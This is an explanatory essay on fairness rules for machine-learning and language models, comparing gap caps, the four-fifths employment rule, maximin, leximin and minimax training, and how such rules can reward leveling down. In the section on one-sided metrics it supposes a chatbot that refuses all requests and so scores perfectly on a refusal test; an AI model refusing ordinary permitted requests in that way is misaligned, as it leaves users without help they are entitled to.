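| Model | Better-served group | Worse-served group | Difference | Ratio of scores | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 60 | 50 | 10 | 0.833 | 1.25 |
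| G | 96 | 84 | 12 | 0.875 | 4.0 |
| H | 98 | 94 | 4 | 0.959 | 3.0 |

Ranked from most to least equal, the models are H, F, G by the difference in scores; H, G, F by the ratio of scores; and F, H, G by the ratio of error rates. H is much less equal than F by the ratio of error rates because the worse-served group in H gets three times as many wrong answers as the other group, while in F both groups get wrong answers about half the time.

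All three measures allow leveling down, because lowering only the best group's score makes a model look more equal on each of them, as it does on most measures of spread across languages. The measures differ in how far that score has to fall. To get model D through a 10-point cap this way, a developer has to lower Group 1 from 95 to 84. A rule that the lowest score be at least four-fifths of the highest requires a cut only to 92.5, while a rule that the highest error rate be at most 1.25 times the lowest requires a cut to 79.2.

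The gap measures also respond differently when a model gets worse for everyone. Halving all the scores halves the difference between them but leaves their ratio unchanged. In model A, it would also lower the ratio of error rates from 3 to about 1.2, so the model would look nearly fair on that measure despite being much worse.

As models improve, a difference cap may stop having any effect. Once every group scores above 90, for example, no gap can exceed 10 points, so a 10-point cap rules nothing out. Yet one group can still get wrong answers ten times as often as another, as happens at scores of 99 and 99.9. That disparity is serious if the wrong answers are dangerous medical advice, but it may not be worth a rule if they are trivia mistakes.

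### The four-fifths rule in US employment

US employers have been subject to a ratio cap since 1978. That year, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the employer selects. The agencies generally treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact" (EEOC, 2024).

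Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and an employer hires 60 from one and 40 from the other. The ratio of the hiring rates is 40/60, or 0.67, which fails. If the employer hires only 50 from the first group, the ratio becomes 40/50, or 0.80, which passes. Ten fewer people are hired, with no gain for the second group.

An employer that had to fill exactly 100 posts couldn't do this. It could instead move five offers to the second group, which would be enough, since 45/55 is 0.82. As in the example of the 20 interviews, the total is fixed, so any offer one group loses goes to the other. A language model developer is more like an employer who can leave posts empty.

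In the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, the agencies describe the ratio as a rule of thumb that supports an initial inference and a request for more information but doesn't settle a case. They would disregard a failing ratio if an employer had picked three of 20 men and one of ten women, because the numbers are too small. They would also find adverse impact despite some passing ratios. If an arrest-record check disqualified 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white applicants, the selection rates would be 90% and 96%, a passing ratio of 0.94. The agencies would in effect compare failure rates instead, and find adverse impact because Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified.

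An employer whose procedure fails the ratio test can also keep it by validating it, usually with evidence that it predicts or reflects job performance. If two procedures are about equally valid, the guidelines direct the employer to use the one with less adverse impact. Applied to language models, this approach would not push the developer of D toward B, because B isn't an equally good model. Under a plain gap cap, the developer couldn't defend D on that ground.

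The guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they are unconstitutional, but noted that they were still in effect. The National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that in July the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November rescinding the interpretive guidelines, effective in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review. As of early December 2026, the EEOC does not seem to have issued a final rule.

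Rescinding the guidelines would not end liability for unequal results, which rests on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. Congress amended Title VII in 1991 to set out how such claims work, and the National Law Review notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it. The Office of Legal Counsel reads the statute as covering only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Some states and cities, by contrast, are requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) had extended the guidelines to such tools and, as JD Supra describes it, applied the four-fifths rule to selection with AI.

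The Office of Legal Counsel's main complaint resembles the leveling-down objection. The office argues that liability for unequal results pushes employers to change the results by race, so that members of one group are "balanced down". Its leading example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, had used an exam to decide whom to consider for promotion. White firefighters did better on it than others, and the city threw out the results because it feared a lawsuit over the disparity. By itself, this took promotions away from the people who had done well and gave none to anyone else.

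The Court ruled against the city, which had no strong basis in evidence to believe it would be liable. Fear of failing a rule can therefore cause leveling down even where the rule would not have required it. But one case can't show how often this happens, and the opinion is an argument for narrowing liability that includes no estimate of how many employers improved their procedures instead.

### What the case for caps establishes

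Gap caps are easy to audit, but that is no reason to prefer them to worst-group rules, which are even easier. An auditor who has the group scores can apply a gap cap with one subtraction, without knowing what other models the developer could have built. The worst-group score can be read directly from the same figures. Ease of auditing does favor simple rules in general, and the federal agencies gave much the same reason for preferring the four-fifths rule to tests of statistical significance, which often miss real differences in small samples.

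A cap does have one practical advantage over a minimum score. Nobody has to decide what score is good enough, because the best-served group's score is the standard. If a chatbot answers 90% of medical questions correctly in one dialect, that is decent evidence that it could do so in another. The comparison is much less informative when the groups have different test questions or when one language has far less training text.

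Gaps are also hard to audit because chance alone can produce large ones. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of 20 languages, and the evaluator uses a separate test of 250 questions per language. The gap between the best and worst results will average about 9 points, so many such models would fail a 10-point cap. The employment agencies faced a similar problem with small groups of applicants. In one of their examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, a failing ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black selection rate would have been higher than the white rate. The agencies therefore don't act on differences that a single hire could reverse.

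A more substantial defense is that caps put pressure on developers who could improve the worst group but haven't done so. The multiplier derivation supports this: with a multiplier of 0.50, Group 3's weight rises from 0.15 to 0.65 while Group 1's stays positive at 0.10, so a developer with an affordable way to improve Group 3 has a much stronger reason to use it. Commercial interest may strengthen the effect, because few companies want to give worse answers to their largest group of customers.

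This reply shows that a cap can help the worst-served group when improving its service is easier than degrading another group's. It doesn't show that developers will usually be in that position, and when they aren't, the cap rewards degrading service. The pressure to improve also stops once a model passes. Model B passes with Group 3 at 70, so its developer gains nothing under the cap by raising that to 74. Model D's developer has already made that improvement, but the model still fails because Group 1 improved by more.

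The last defense is that a gap can serve as a warning, as it does in diagnosis, without being a target. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, give a reason to keep these uses separate. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it, and they argue that fairness measures are especially prone to this. These measures simplify the moral ideas behind them, and one can't tell from the data alone why groups differ or how each outcome affects the people who receive it. Enforcing equality on the measure can therefore fail to produce the fair result it was meant to achieve, or even harm the people it was meant to protect.

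A number can become a target even if it is officially only a warning. The four-fifths rule was officially only meant to prompt further questions, but an employer that passed it usually didn't have to produce any evidence of validity. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 19 to 34 items of documentation that the guidelines treat as essential for a validation study, depending on its type. An employer could avoid that work by raising the ratio to 0.80. If the lower selection rate was 40%, cutting the higher rate from 60% to 50% would be enough.

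The defense holds if developers must explain the group scores, not just shrink the gap, to clear the warning. A developer who responded to a question about A's gap by submitting B would then have to explain why Group 3 still scores 70.

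## What a worst-group rule rewards

A worst-group rule depends only on the lowest group score, so a developer can't satisfy it by lowering the best-served group's score. But the rule doesn't penalize leveling down, and it can require a very large loss for most users to achieve a very small gain for a few. The five invented models show both problems.

| Model | Group 1 (60%) | Group 2 (25%) | Group 3 (15%) | Average | Worst-group score | Maximin rank |
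|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 78 | 70 | 84.0 | 70 | tied for 4th |
| B | 80 | 78 | 70 | 78.0 | 70 | tied for 4th |
| C | 84 | 79 | 74 | 81.25 | 74 | tied for 2nd |
| D | 95 | 82 | 74 | 88.6 | 74 | tied for 2nd |
| E | 75 | 75 | 74.5 | 74.9 | 74.5 | 1st |

Leveling down can't raise a model's lowest score, so under maximin the damaged model never ranks above the original. Under a 10-point gap cap, by contrast, B passes and A fails.

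Still, A and B tie at 70, although B is a leveled-down version of A. C and D tie at 74, although D scores 11 points higher than C on Group 1 and three points higher on Group 2. The developer of D could lower both of those groups to 74 and keep its rank. Under maximin, a loss to a better-off group counts only once that group falls below all the others.

Measured scores rarely tie exactly, but when true scores are equal, chance may decide which model ranks higher. Suppose an evaluator tests A and B on separate samples of 250 questions for Group 3. Both have a true score of 70, with a standard error of about 2.9 points, so B scores higher about half the time. Giving both models the same questions would remove some of this noise, but someone would still have to break any ties.

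Ties are especially common when one group's questions are hard for every model. If no attainable model can score above 74 for Group 3, then all models that score 74 there and at least 74 elsewhere are equally good under maximin, even if some score much higher than others for the other 85% of users. Groups often differ in how much a model can do for them. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, predicted incomes from US census data for 400 combinations of state, grouping and predictive feature. They measured how far each group's predictions could improve on a simple baseline. The two groups' possible improvements were within a factor of 1.25 of each other in only 27% of the combinations.

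### Half a point for Group 3

E beats D under maximin because Group 3 scores half a point higher with E, even though Group 1 scores 20 points lower and Group 2 seven points lower. If 1,000 users ask one question each, Groups 1 and 2 together get 137.5 fewer right answers from E than from D on average, and Group 3 gets 0.75 more.

If Group 3's gain required these losses, this is a trade rather than leveling down, with about 183 right answers lost for each one gained. Group 3 benefits, so the complaint that nobody does doesn't apply. Critics of the trade have to claim that benefits to better-served people can outweigh a benefit to the worst-served, which is more controversial.

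But both objections arise because maximin gives no weight to anything above the lowest score. It therefore doesn't penalize a pointless loss to Group 1, and it favors accepting a loss of any size that helps Group 3 slightly.

The economist John Harsanyi attacked Rawls's use of maximin on these grounds in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). In one example, someone can take a dull, badly paid job in New York or an excellent one in Chicago, but has to fly to get to Chicago. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is dying in a plane crash, so under maximin the person should stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is. In another, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One would recover fully, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under Rawls's principle, the cancer patient should get the drug because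 that patient is worse off.

The job example applies fairly directly to the table. Someone who didn't know their group would have an 88.6% chance of a right answer from D and about a 75% chance from E. E would be better for them only if they turned out to be in Group 3, which has a 15% probability, and then only by half a percentage point. E would still win under a worst-group rule if Group 3 were one user in ten thousand.

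Rawls thought that sacrificing the interests of the worst-off for a larger total treats them merely as a means. Harsanyi answered that denying people a resource they don't own isn't using them. If it were, he argued, ignoring one person's important need to meet another's trivial one would be a worse case of using someone. Harsanyi also conceded that such examples are rather special, and that in most situations Rawls's theory and utilitarianism would recommend much the same. How much the disagreement matters for models depends on how often a choice like the one between D and E comes up.

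Judging by the average also allows extreme trades. With the population shares in the table, a one-point gain for Group 1 makes up for a loss of up to four points for Group 3. If Group 3 were 1% of users, the same gain would make up for a loss of up to 60 points. Someone might want a rule that never lets tiny gains for many well-off people justify a much larger loss for the worst-off. *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010) proves that this requirement leads to maximin, if one also accepts that copying every person the same number of times shouldn't change a verdict.

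A rule can avoid both extremes if it gives up the condition about copies. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne describe such a rule in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*. For three people, it gives the lowest level a weight of 4, the middle one 2 and the highest 1. Applied to group scores, it gives D a total of 555 and E a total of 523, so it ranks D higher. However, its rankings can reverse when the population is copied. The rule prefers two people at 3 and 10 to two people at 5, but it prefers four people at 5 to two at 3 and two at 10. Fleurbaey and colleagues find the copying condition highly plausible, so they don't think giving it up is a good solution. These reversals may matter less to an evaluator with a fixed list of groups.

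### A game between a learner and a regulator

Developers can also train a model for its worst group from the start. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, give an algorithm for this, which came before the work on lexicographic fairness by most of the same researchers. It works with errors, so it minimizes the highest group error. Training is again a game, here between a learner, who chooses models, and a regulator, who decides how much each group's errors count:

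1. Each group starts with a weight equal to its share of the data.
2. The learner finds the model with the lowest weighted sum of group errors.
3. The regulator multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × that group's error), where η sets the size of the steps.
4. The learner and regulator repeat these moves for many rounds. The final model picks one of the learner's models at random for each prediction.

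Suppose the learner starts with model D, whose group error rates are 0.05, 0.18 and 0.26, and η is 1. After one round, the groups' shares of the weight move from 60%, 25% and 15% to about 56%, 27% and 17%. If the learner kept choosing D, the shares would be about 22%, 33% and 45% after ten rounds. A learner with other models available would probably switch long before then to one that has a lower error rate on Group 3.

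With K groups, (ln K)/(2ε²) rounds are enough to bring the highest group error within ε of the lowest attainable value. For three groups and a tolerance of one percentage point, that is about 5,500 rounds. The proof assumes that the learner finds the best model in every round. This is realistic for linear regression, but with classifiers the learner can generally only approximate the best model.

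The regulator multiplies weights only by positive numbers, so no group's weight can become negative, as Group 1's can under a gap cap. The learner therefore never gains from giving a group wrong answers. But Group 1's weight can shrink almost to zero, and then the learner loses little by serving that group badly.

Gaps often narrow under a worst-group rule anyway. When no group can improve without a loss to another, the developer can usually keep improving results for the worst-off group by making others worse off, until a second group is just as badly off. Diana and colleagues saw this in data on crime in 1,594 US communities, grouped by their largest racial group. The minimax model had nearly equal errors for three groups and a slightly lower error for white communities. A high worst-group score also limits the gap, as *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) points out. If the lowest accuracy is 74%,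 no two groups can be more than 26 points apart.

### Why minimax beats equal error

A minimax model is at least as good for every group as any model from the same class with equal group errors. Suppose every group has an error of g in the equal-error model. The highest group error in that model is then also g, and no model in the class has a lower highest group error than the minimax model. Every group in the minimax model therefore has an error of g or less.

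A developer who can change each group's errors separately can easily build an equal-error model by training a minimax model, then adding errors for every group that does better than the worst one. Diana and colleagues describe this method to show what is wrong with equal error as a goal.

The result doesn't extend fully to gap caps that allow some difference. E is the minimax choice, but its scores for Groups 1 and 2 are lower than those of the damaged version of D that passes a 10-point cap with scores of 84, 82 and 74. Still, switching from a model that passes a cap of c points to the minimax model lowers any group's score by at most c points. In the capped model, no group scores more than c points above the lowest, and that lowest score can't be higher than the minimax model's lowest score.

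One experiment in *Minimax Group Fairness* is a pure case of leveling down. The task was to predict hourly bike rentals in Seoul, with the four seasons as groups. Moving from the minimax model to the equal-error model raised the errors for winter and autumn to the minimax value and changed nothing else. Nobody needs fairness between seasons, but the experiment used linear regression, for which the minimax algorithm's guarantees hold.

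The result on COMPAS was worse. This dataset of arrests in Broward County, Florida, is a standard test for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. Diana and colleagues grouped 4,904 people by each combination of race and sex, and used the same type of classifier for both methods. Group errors ranged from about 0.295 to 0.325 under minimax but were all between 0.38 and 0.39 under equal error, so even the worst-served group's error was about six percentage points higher than under minimax.

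They explain that once the highest errors had come down to the minimax value, equality required raising the lower ones, and the only way to do so happened to make the model worse for every group. This example shows how much harm an equality constraint can do, though the harm probably doesn't have to be this large. Neither method is guaranteed to find the best possible classifier on such data, so part of the difference may come from the equal-error algorithm missing a better solution. The comparison also uses errors on the training data.

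### A limit on group errors instead of a minimum

Diana and colleagues also offer a relaxed version of their algorithm, which minimizes the average error while keeping every group's error at or below a limit γ that the developer chooses. The regulator now gives each group an extra weight, which it raises when the group's error is above γ and lowers, though never below zero, when the error is below γ. The learner adds this weight to the group's share of the population, so every group always counts for at least its share.

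With γ at 25.5%, only E qualifies among the five models. With γ at 26%, C, D and E all qualify, and the algorithm chooses D because it has the highest average score. Half a point of slack for Group 3 is enough to avoid the extreme trade. The relaxed version also rules out leveling down. If another attainable model were better for one group and worse for none, it would stay within the limit and have a lower average error, so the algorithm would choose it instead.

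The slack matters most close to the minimax solution. On the crime data, average error rose as the highest group error fell, along a convex curve, so each further reduction of the same size raised the average by at least as much as the one before. The maximin solution is always at the end of such a curve, where helping the worst group raises average error the most. The drawback of the relaxed version is that somebody has to choose γ, which works much like a fixed floor and requires the same sort of judgment about how much error is acceptable.

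### Breaking ties

A developer who wants to keep maximin's priority for the worst-off group can add a rule for ties. The simplest rule sets γ at the minimax error and ranks models with equally good worst-group scores by their average. This puts A above B and D above C.

Like the lexical version of Rawls's principle, the leximin rule breaks ties in the lowest score by comparing the second-lowest, and then continues up the list. D beats C because its second-lowest score is 82 and C's is 79. A and B tie on their two lowest scores, and A wins on the third, 90 to 80. Leveling down always makes a model rank lower under leximin, because it lowers at least one score in the sorted list and raises none.

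Leximin still ranks E first, because it turns to the second-lowest score only when the lowest scores are equal. Nebel and Stefánsson write in *Calibration Dilemmas in the Ethics of Distribution* that most people now working on the ethics of distribution consider leximin implausibly extreme for this reason. Leximin fixes maximin's indifference to leveling down but not its problem of extreme trades.

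Leximin is also sensitive to small mistakes. Diana and colleagues give an example in their paper on lexicographic fairness, with two classifiers and three groups. One classifier has group errors of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The other has a slightly higher error for the first group, say 0.502, and errors of 0 and 0.5 for the second and third. Leximin picks the first classifier because its highest error is lower. Suppose a developer overestimates the lowest achievable highest error as 0.501. An even mixture of the two classifiers, with errors of 0.501, 0.25 and 0.25, then qualifies and is chosen because it minimizes the second-highest error. The overestimate of a tenth of a percentage point has raised the lowest group error from 0 to 0.25.

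They accept a model as approximately fair if it meets the leximin conditions for some set of small errors at each step. Their algorithm trains in stages, minimizing the highest group error, then the highest sum of any two group errors while holding the first result in place, then the highest sum of any three. Using sums keeps the problem convex and therefore tractable. They prove that the algorithm is efficient for regression with a convex loss. For classification, it needs a subroutine that solves ordinary weighted classification problems, and it succeeds with high probability.

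The guarantee also carries over to new data, but it gets weaker with each stage. If every group's training error is within β of its true error, the tolerance grows by 2β per stage. With three groups, three stages and a β of 0.01, it grows by 0.06 in total. With 50 languages and 50 stages, it would grow by 1, the full range of an error rate, so the guarantee would be worthless for the worst-served language. An evaluator could stop after a few stages, but leximin would then no longer break every tie.

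Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, add a different condition, "no unnecessary harm". They consider only models on the Pareto frontier, where no group can do better unless another does worse, and choose the one with the lowest worst-group loss. Of the five models, only D and E are on the frontier, and D would be chosen if E were not available.

This condition rules out leveling down but doesn't settle every tie. Suppose a sixth model scores 85 for Group 1, 88 for Group 2 and 74 for Group 3. It and D are both on the frontier, since each scores higher than the other for one group, and their worst-group scores are equal. D has the higher average, 88.6 to 84.1. Leximin ranks the new model first because its second-lowest score, 85, is higher than D's. Breaking the tie therefore involves a choice about which group to help, even if everyone agrees that no group's score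 should be lowered without a gain for another.

A large loss in overall accuracy can look reasonable when the worst-served group gains a lot. Martinez and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, with eight groups defined by age, ethnicity and whether the patient survived. Ordinary training reached 89.5% accuracy overall but only 19.0% for the worst-served group. Their method reached 76.2% overall and 72.6% for the worst-served group. It lowered overall accuracy by 13.3 points, about the same loss as choosing E over D, but raised the worst group's accuracy by nearly 54 points.

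They also tried to equalize accuracy further by adjusting the finished model's predictions. The gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 17.1 to 11.4 points, but the average across groups fell from 78.3% to 72.3%, and the worst group's accuracy hardly changed, at 72.0%. They call these corrections harmful and leave it to policymakers whether to use them.

### When ties can't happen

In some settings, minimax training needs no repair. Han and colleagues note that minimizing the worst group's loss guarantees only weak Pareto optimality, meaning that no other model is better for every group. C meets this condition when compared with D, because Group 3 does equally well in both. But Han and colleagues also prove that two minimax models can't tie like this if the loss is strictly convex in the model's parameters. Averaging the two models' parameters would produce a model with a lower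 worst-group loss, so neither could have been the minimax solution.

*M²FGB* (2025), which presents a way to train boosted models for the worst group, claims more broadly that in convex settings a minimax solution never hurts a privileged group unless the unprivileged group improves. Ordinary convexity doesn't guarantee this. Suppose one parameter affects only Group 1's loss and another affects only Group 3's. Both losses can be convex, but once Group 3's is as low as possible, any value of Group 1's parameter that keeps Group 1's loss below Group 3's gives a minimax solution, even if Group 1's loss is much higher than it needs to be.

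Language models seem closer to this counterexample than to the case where ties can't happen, because they can often treat groups separately and their loss isn't convex in their parameters. An evaluator who chooses among finished models also can't average them. A tie-breaking rule is therefore useful, even if it sometimes changes nothing. *OxonFair* (2024), a paper on a toolkit for enforcing fairness measures, notes that minimax methods and ordinary training find indistinguishable solutions when ordinary training is already minimax optimal.

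### Metrics that count only one kind of mistake

All of this assumes that a higher group score means better service, which isn't true of some common metrics. One is the true positive rate, or recall, which for a cancer-risk classifier is the share of future cancer patients it flags as high risk. A classifier that flags everyone as high risk is useless, but its true positive rate is 100% in every group, so it has a perfect worst-group score and no gap.

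Maximin rewards leveling down here rather than merely tolerating it. If a careful screening model finds 75% of future cancers in its worst-served group, replacing it with one that flags everybody raises the worst-group score from 75% to 100%. Likewise, a chatbot that refuses all requests gets full marks on a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests in every language. None of the tie-breaking rules help, because the useless model either wins outright or ties with others that are also perfect on the metric.

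The false positive rate has the opposite weakness, because a classifier that always predicts the negative class has no false positives. Diana and colleagues therefore regard the exact minimax problem for either rate as trivial, and use their relaxed version to limit one kind of error while minimizing overall error. On COMPAS, the model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 0.37 in its worst group. Reducing that rate to zero raised overall error to 0.44, while limiting it to 0.05 gave an overall error of 0.39.

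Another remedy is to define groups partly by the correct answer, as Martinez and colleagues did when they separated patients who died from those who survived. A model that predicts death for everyone then scores 100% on the groups who died and 0% on the groups who survived, so its worst-group score is zero. In the chatbot test, the evaluator would score harmless and dangerous requests separately in each language, and a chatbot that refused everything would fail on the harmless ones.

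## When closing a gap costs accuracy, and when it only makes the model worse

A rule can reward leveling down without causing it, because developers may find a better way to satisfy the rule. Experiments with trained models give some idea of what happens in practice. Many papers on fairness in machine learning describe a trade-off in which overall accuracy falls so that a worse-served group can do better. Some experiments found roughly this. In others the worse-served group did worse too, and a few studies found hardly any loss of accuracy.

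### The frontier for two groups

A chart can show every attainable model, with the better-served group's score on the horizontal axis and the worse-served group's score on the vertical axis. The models fill a region whose upper right edge is the Pareto frontier, where one group's score can rise only if the other's falls. If a model is inside the region, its developer could raise at least one group's score without lowering the other's.

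Here are four invented models for a population in which the better-served group makes up 80% of users.

| Model | Better-served group | Worse-served group | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 92 | 70 | 87.6 | 22 |
| Q | 88 | 78 | 86.0 | 10 |
| R | 80 | 70 | 78.0 | 10 |
| S | 76 | 66 | 74.0 | 10 |

P and Q are on the frontier. Moving from P to Q is a trade in which the better-served group loses four points and the other group gains eight. R and S are inside the region. R is a leveled-down version of P, and S is worse than P for both groups.

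The other three models all have a lower average than P and a gap of 10 points instead of 22. "Accuracy fell and the gap narrowed" therefore describes all three, although one is a trade, one is pure leveling down and one is a loss for everyone. With two groups of known size, a reader could work out both scores from the exact average and gap. That isn't possible with three groups, or when a paper reports average accuracy next to a gap in another measure, such as the true positive rate.

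The frontier also changes over time. If the developer collects more data on the worse-served group, a model that scores 92 and 78 may become attainable, and Q is then inside the region too. It may then no longer be necessary to lower one group's accuracy to raise the other's.

### Why accuracy-maximizing methods change borderline cases

Some methods lower the better-off group's results even though they could raise the other group's instead. Mittelstadt and colleagues trace this to an omission in the definitions of many fairness measures. Demographic parity, for example, requires a classifier to give positive decisions to the same share of each group, but it doesn't specify the share. A lender could meet it by approving everyone or by approving no one. Developers usually pick the most accurate classifier that meets the requirement, and accuracy is highest when the method changes the least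 certain decisions.

Suppose a lender approves applicants who have more than a 50% chance of repaying. Approving someone with a 49% chance is the right decision 49% of the time, while rejecting them is right 51% of the time, so approval loses an average of 0.02 correct decisions. Approving someone with a 20% chance loses an average of 0.6.

Suppose there are 100 applicants in each of two groups, and the lender approves 50 from Group 1 and 30 from Group 2. The strongest rejected applicants in Group 2 have chances of repaying of 49%, 48%, 47% and so on, and the weakest approved applicants in Group 1 have chances of 51%, 52%, 53% and so on. The lender could equalize the approval rates by approving 20 more people from Group 2, which would lose 4.2 correct decisions on average. Or it could approve ten more from Group 2 and reject ten from Group 1, which would lose only 2.2 because the affected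 applicants' chances are closer to 50%. A method that maximizes accuracy while equalizing the rates picks the second option.

Unless the lender is short of money, rejecting ten more people in Group 1 doesn't help Group 2. The lender could have given Group 2 twice as many extra loans and left Group 1's decisions unchanged, but it would have made two more wrong decisions among 200 applicants. Mittelstadt and colleagues call the option with fewer errors the path of least resistance.

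The same loss of accuracy can reduce recall even more. If a cancer classifier stops flagging a patient with a 51% risk, it loses 0.51 true positives and avoids 0.49 false alarms on average. Accuracy barely changes, but recall falls by almost as much as it would for a patient with a slightly higher risk.

Sam Corbett-Davies and others proved in 2017 that this kind of strategy is optimal when a classifier's probabilities are accurate for every group. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite work by Michael Lohaus, who found that several methods for enforcing demographic parity make statistically indistinguishable decisions about individuals, although only some explicitly adjust borderline cases. The strategy requires a classifier that can at least roughly tell the groups apart.

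Changing a classifier's decisions to help the worse-served group works only for measures such as selection rate and recall, which rise when the classifier predicts yes more often. If the measure is accuracy and the classifier already picks the more likely answer in every case, changing any decision lowers the group's expected score. The developer can then close the gap only by finding new information or a better training method, or by making the model worse for the better-served group.

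### Experiments with two toolkits

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. The Fairlearn example trains decision trees on the Adult dataset of US census records to predict who has a high income. They ran it three times, equalizing the selection rate, the true positive rate and the true negative rate between men and women. They also allowed deeper trees than the original example did, so that the model could treat the groups differently.

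Each time, the rate rose for the disadvantaged group and fell for the advantaged one. The rates that fell were men's selection rate and true positive rate, and women's true negative rate. An AI Fairness 360 example that reweights the training data showed the same pattern. Some of that toolkit's other examples didn't improve fairness even on the data they were meant to fit.

These runs don't amount to pure leveling down, because the disadvantaged group gained. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that the results can't show whether the other group's loss was necessary. In a later experiment in the same paper, on the Adult data, a minimum rate constraint gave women the same selection rate as demographic parity had, without lowering the rate for men. In this case, then, the men's loss under parity was not necessary for the women's gain.

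### Face classifiers that got worse for everyone

Results were worse in computer vision. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) tested fairness methods on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs with labels for features such as eyeglasses. The groups were men and women, as labeled in the dataset. The methods included showing the model more examples from some groups, adding a penalty for unequal results, and training on synthetic images.

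Nearly all of the methods reduced the standard gap measures, and nearly all lowered accuracy for both groups. In terms of the invented models, the developers had moved from P to S, but the figures they reported looked like a move to Q. When Zietlow and colleagues gradually strengthened one of the penalties, the gap in true positive rates kept shrinking and worst-group accuracy kept falling. Something similar happened with a much simpler kind of classifier on the COMPAS data, where the equal-error model did worse for every group than the minimax model.

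Their explanation starts by splitting a group's error on new images into three parts. Noise, N, is error that no model could avoid, because the same image could fairly get different labels. Bias, B, is the systematic error of a model that can't fit the pattern in the data. Variance, V, is error that depends on which examples happened to be in the training set. The gap between two groups is then roughly

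|(N₁ + B₁ + V₁) − (N₂ + B₂ + V₂)|.

A simple model makes many mistakes on its own training data, mostly from noise and bias, so balancing the groups' errors on that data tends to balance them on new data too. A deep network can fit its training images almost perfectly, which leaves bias close to zero. Noise is zero by construction, because CelebA gives each image only one label. The gap on new images is then roughly |V₁ − V₂|, the difference in how well the model generalizes to each group.

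Most of the fairness methods act only on the training data, where the model makes almost no errors on either group, so there is almost no gap to correct. They can still shrink the gap on new images by making the model more like a random guesser, which tends to narrow the gap because random guessing gives every group the same true positive rate. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that some penalties add noise to training and that some synthetic images are misleading, but they don't establish which causes matter most.

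If the problem is generalization, more varied data should help. Zietlow and colleagues tested this with an image generator. They generated each new image from a random blend of a photograph and several similar ones with the same label, and gave it that label too. An adaptive version of the method used held-out images to find the worst-served group after each training step, then added synthetic images for that group. The table gives averages over 32 labels, in percent or percentage points.

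| Groups and training set | Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, 10,000 images | Ordinary training | 89.41 | 85.68 | 23.18 |
| Two groups, 10,000 images | Adaptive synthetic images | 89.57 | 85.93 | 25.00 |
| Four groups, 160,000 images | Ordinary training | 87.37 | 61.74 | 21.99 |
| Four groups, 160,000 images | Adaptive synthetic images | 85.77 | 68.06 | 12.27 |

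With two groups, both accuracy figures rose slightly, but the gap in true positive rates widened by almost two points. Under a cap on that gap, this improvement would have counted as a decline.

With four groups, average accuracy fell by 1.6 points and worst-group accuracy rose by 6.3, which looks like a real trade. Adding synthetic images without targeting the worst-served group changed almost nothing, so the targeting produced these changes. The groups combined sex with the correct answer, for example men with eyeglasses and men without. A classifier that predicts "eyeglasses" more often gets more wearers right and more non-wearers wrong, so defining groups partly by the correct answer makes some trade very likely.

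Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging models by worst-group accuracy and collecting more data for the worst-served group. Chris Russell co-wrote both their paper and the one by Mittelstadt and colleagues, so the two aren't fully independent.

### A 2026 benchmark of fairness without harm

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) directly measured which groups gain and lose in a newer benchmark, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (large vision-language models, which answer questions about images). They compared 13 bias-mitigation methods with ordinary training on seven image datasets, including faces, skin lesions and birds. The comparison took more than 10,000 hours on A100 chips, largely because they tuned every method separately, including ordinary training. Earlier studies had often compared a carefully tuned new method with a poorly tuned baseline.

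They sorted each result by whether it was better or worse than ordinary training for each of two groups. The last column of this table totals their test results for all 13 methods. One method couldn't handle one dataset, which leaves 90 results.

| Compared with ordinary training | RandAugment | GapReg | GroupDRO | All methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better for both groups | 7 | 0 | 1 | 29 |
| Better only for the worse-served group | 0 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
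| Worse for both groups | 0 | 5 | 5 | 39 |
| Better only for the better-served group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

The trade-off that so many papers assume was the rarest outcome, occurring in nine of 90 cases. Methods made the model worse for both groups over four times as often. Many of the differences are less than a percentage point, so some individual results may be due to chance, but the overall pattern agrees with what Zietlow and colleagues found.

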